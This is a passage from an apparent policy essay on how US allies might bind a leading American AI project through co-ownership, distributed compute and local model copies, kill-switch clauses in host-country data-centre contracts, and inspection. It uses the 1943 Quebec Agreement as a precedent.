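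Allies that partly owned the leading AI project would not need to inspect it from outside. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes that the United States and its allies carry out the largest training runs together in a US-led public-private partnership. Allied governments could sit on the partnership's board, send engineers to work in it and vote on how it used its models. *Blueprint for multinational AI development* proposes a project of mid-sized economies without the United States, which might give them an alternative supplier but would not bind Washington.

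Britain has tried sharing a decisive weapon before. Under the Quebec Agreement of 1943, British scientists joined the American atomic bomb project, and each government promised not to use the bomb against anyone else without the other's consent. In 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that full cooperation would continue after the war. But in 1946 Congress passed a law that ended most of this cooperation. Few members knew the wartime agreements existed. Britain had to build its own bomb, which it tested in 1952. The United States had broken its word within about a year of no longer needing British help, although it was a democracy and Britain was its closest ally.

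British scientists had taken part in the work, but the factories and the bombs were in America. A shared AI project would bind the United States more firmly if the allies held some of the assets. With a third of the computing power in Norway, France and Japan, and a current copy of the model at each site, the allies would still have working AI if an American government quit the project. This is close to Fearon's remedy of giving away some of the new strength. It is also the arrangement Washington would be least willing to accept, and it would require American companies to give up exclusive control of their most valuable property.

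Allies would also have to make sure that the United States was not secretly running a better project. Katzke and Futerman, who want states to agree not to build superintelligence, expect such a project to be easy to tell apart from civilian AI. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, think civilian and military AI are so intertwined that inspectors would need access to a country's economic and military secrets. Vaynman and Volpe seem closer to the truth at present, since the same chips can do both kinds of work. But a very large project would still need a lot of electricity and many of the world's best researchers, so it might be hard to hide for long.

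Sharing the model also brings dangers. Keeping copies in four countries would give spies four places to steal it from, and a board of governments that disagreed might respond too slowly in a crisis. If the coalition held together, it would be extremely powerful, and countries outside it, such as Brazil or Indonesia, would have no more protection from it than they would from the United States alone.

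### Asking before the gap opens

Allies lose leverage as the leader pulls ahead, and the leader also gives up less by making a deal early, when it cannot yet be sure of winning. Suppose Washington saw only a one in four chance of ever being able to squeeze its allies for a gain of 40. By promising not to, it would give up 10 on average, in return for allied supplies worth 100 to it. Once it had superintelligence, it would be giving up the full 40 for supplies that might be worth 5, so a deal that was easy to make early on would now be against its interests.

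But allies would make the same calculation. If they saw a one in four chance of losing 40, they would value protection against that loss at only about 10, and might prefer to use their bargaining power on tariffs or on keeping American troops. A prime minister who asked for a switch in an American data centre today would also look ridiculous to most voters. The settlements that Ikenberry studied all followed great wars, after which everybody knew what was at stake, whereas allies would have to negotiate this one before anything comparable had happened.

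Forethought's advice to press constantly makes sense for rules and inspections, which allies can tighten over time. It works less well for the kill switch, which Forethought expects governments to take seriously only late. By then the United States might be far enough ahead to refuse it.

Allies could reduce this problem by asking now for terms that seem ordinary but would matter later. A host country such as Norway could use an ordinary data-centre contract with an American company to secure the right to cut the power and to keep a local copy of each new model. The company might accept those terms to get the building finished quickly, but they would be much harder to obtain once it had other places to build.
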